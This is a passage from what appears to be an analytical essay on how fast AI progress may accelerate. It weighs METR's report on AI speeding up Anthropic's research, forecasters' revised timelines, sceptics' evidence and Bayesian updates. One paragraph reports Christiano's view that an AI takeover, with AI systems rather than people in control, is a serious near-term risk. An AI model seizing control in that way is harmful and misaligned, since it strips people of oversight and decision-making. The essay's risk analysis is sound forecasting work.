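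McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was hard to say by exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. This is a reasonable argument for secrecy, but it doesn't make the hidden evidence any more useful to an outsider.

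Anthropic's own estimates had been lower. In August it said that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as it would have been without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). That is compatible with METR's later figures, because a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI is also less than double. It is easy to confuse a comparison with how fast research would go today without AI and a comparison with how fast it went two years ago.

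#### The threshold for accelerated progress

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which applies if the company either observes the acceleration or expects it. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, read the report and the policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on anything it had observed in current ones.

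The announcement is therefore partly a forecast. It deserves some weight of its own, because Anthropic can see everything it removed from METR's report. But it is presumably based mostly on the same evidence as METR's findings, so a reader who has already taken those into account should change their view only a little more. The announcement also describes faster progress at one company in the near future, which could happen in a takeoff that lasts five years.

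### How forecasters moved

On the same day as Anthropic's filing, the AI Futures Project published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which forecast when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of the team, had previously given a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. Lifland's median had been around 2030. All the forecasters now thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

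METR's report was the biggest reason for the change. The team calculated that an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times was five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Mowshowitz reports that Kokotajlo had put the chance of an acceleration like the one that occurred at only about 4%.

Most of this update concerns when the forecasters expect advanced AI, but one part bears on takeoff speed. The team gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Suppose one forecaster gives a 70% chance that a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, and a 50% chance that the more general AI follows by the end of that year. If the general AI can't arrive without the AI researcher, that forecaster must think there is at least a 71% chance (0.5 ÷ 0.7) that the general AI follows within a year, given that the AI researcher arrives in 2027. This is a confident forecast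 of a very quick transition, but only to AI that matches top human experts, not to AI far beyond them.

Nextgov/FCW reported in November that Sentinel, a group that forecasts global catastrophes, had moved its forecast for the arrival of superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. This is also evidence more about when such AI will arrive than about how fast a takeoff would be.

Christiano gave three public lectures in November. He now expects much faster gains in AI capability within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research as it has already automated mathematics. He thinks an AI takeover, in which AI systems rather than people control what happens, is a serious risk within three years and possible within six to twelve months. He says that nobody has a quantitative model or reference class for calculating that risk, and that any figure is a subjective opinion.

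Christiano is the best-known gradualist, so an alarmed forecast from him is more informative than one from someone who always expected a fast takeoff. He also worked on AI safety for the US government until 2026 and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so he may know things that outsiders don't. But he may still hold his earlier view, which allowed for accelerating research.

Mowshowitz thinks these changes are in a reasonable direction but worries that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if none existed by the end of 2028. He reasons that observations of past progress are noisy, and that a small error in the estimated rate of acceleration produces a large error in the predicted date. He also asks why anyone needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying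 for months.

If a reader already believed the companies, they had taken most of this evidence into account before November, and their estimate should have changed little when METR's report appeared. Forecasts that rest on the report aren't independent of it. Someone who starts at 20% and multiplies their odds by 1.5 for METR and by another 1.5 each for the AI Futures Project, Sentinel and Christiano ends at 56%, but much of that rise comes from counting one investigation four times.

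### What sceptics see in the same record

Naam and the economists Garicano and Imas had already argued from the returns to research that an explosion was unlikely. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* adds evidence from ordinary use of AI. Many forecasts extrapolate METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. Naam compared these extrapolations with data OpenAI and Google had released on their internal use of AI. Real work was messier than METR's tests, and AI could handle only much shorter tasks. Between June and October, the length of task that AI completed with 80% success at OpenAI grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart predicted.

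Naam says this is because tests favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. According to METR, Anthropic's index may exaggerate progress for the same reason, but it has also sometimes understated growth in AI's real-world effects.

Naam used little or no data from Anthropic because the company had not released comparable figures, while METR studied only Anthropic. Both could be right if AI is improving quickly at well-specified tasks and slowly at everything else, or if Anthropic is pulling ahead of its rivals. The first possibility would resemble the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe, and would make a general takeoff to far beyond human level less likely.

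Suppose the reader who went from 20% to 27% because of METR's doubling thinks Naam's finding had a 50% chance of turning up if a fast takeoff lies ahead and a 70% chance if a gradual one does. That reader would return to about 21%. These probabilities are guesses, but someone who takes both findings seriously can end up almost where they started.

AI revenue growth also appears to be accelerating. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was on course to grow 8-fold in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so Anthropic's rising share of the total would have raised the combined growth rate even if neither company had grown faster than before.

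The total can speed up in this way even if neither company does. If one company starts with revenue of 90 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with 10 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. This can happen in both scenarios, so the likelihood ratio of the revenue figures is close to 1. Todd thinks the test will come once Anthropic earns most of the revenue. If it still grows tenfold a year then, the industry as a whole will have accelerated.

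### Surveys of AI researchers

A layperson might prefer to use a probability from a large group of experts. In a survey that Grace and colleagues published in January 2024, the median AI researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of reaching human level. A fast takeoff has a one-year limit, so by the same measure the researchers' median probability for one should be no more than 10%.

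The respondents answered in 2023, before reasoning models existed and before AI wrote most of the code at leading laboratories, so their median is a poor guide to what researchers think today. But unlike the forecasts of November 2026, it predates METR's report, so a newcomer can use it as a prior and then update on the recent evidence without counting anything twice. A likelihood ratio of 1.5 for the doubled pace would raise a prior of 10% to 14%. A ratio of 3 would raise it to 25%, but would need a stronger reading of the report than its redactions allow.

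The researchers also had no more direct evidence about takeoff than anyone else, and most of them did not study how AI affects the pace of research. More recent expert opinion comes from people who do study it, such as the staff of METR and the AI Futures Project. But these groups are small, and people who expect AI to change the world quickly are more likely to take such jobs, so their views can't replace a new survey of the field.

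### What 2027 could show

The table gives the probabilities a hypothetical reader might assign in advance to four possible observations by the end of 2027, and how each observation would change a credence of 20%. The observations overlap, so the reader can't simply apply all four ratios in turn.

| Observation | If takeoff will be fast | If gradual | New credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models gain 60 points a year or more on its index | 50% | 20% | 38% |
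| AI does more of the research, but the gain stays near 30 points | 15% | 45% | 8% |
| In companies' real work, AI completes tasks as long as the test trends predict | 50% | 30% | 29% |
| No superhuman AI researcher exists yet | 50% | 60% | 17% |

The first two rows distinguish a continuing climb from a single step. The last row would count heavily against the AI Futures Project's dates, but it has little effect on the case for a fast takeoff, because a takeoff could start late and still be fast.

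Some results would be hard to interpret. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. If companies do, a steady pace in 2027 won't show how fast AI could have progressed otherwise. Flat test scores could also mean that the tests had run out of hard questions. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November review of public models, concludes that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Records of what AI achieves in real research would therefore be more useful than another rise in test scores.

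It would also help to know what caused any further acceleration. If the pace rose only when new data centres opened, that would fit a takeoff over several years. If it kept rising on a nearly fixed stock of chips, that would favour a fast takeoff, because it would show that thinking can substitute for experiments. Outsiders could learn this only if companies let groups such as METR publish more of what they find.

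If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, observers could start timing what follows. Suppose someone counts its arrival as the start of the takeoff and still thinks there is a 20% chance that the takeoff will be fast. Suppose they also think a fast takeoff would be equally likely to finish at any point in the following year. If AI had not moved far beyond human level after six months, their estimate would fall to about 11%, and after nine months it would fall to about 6%.
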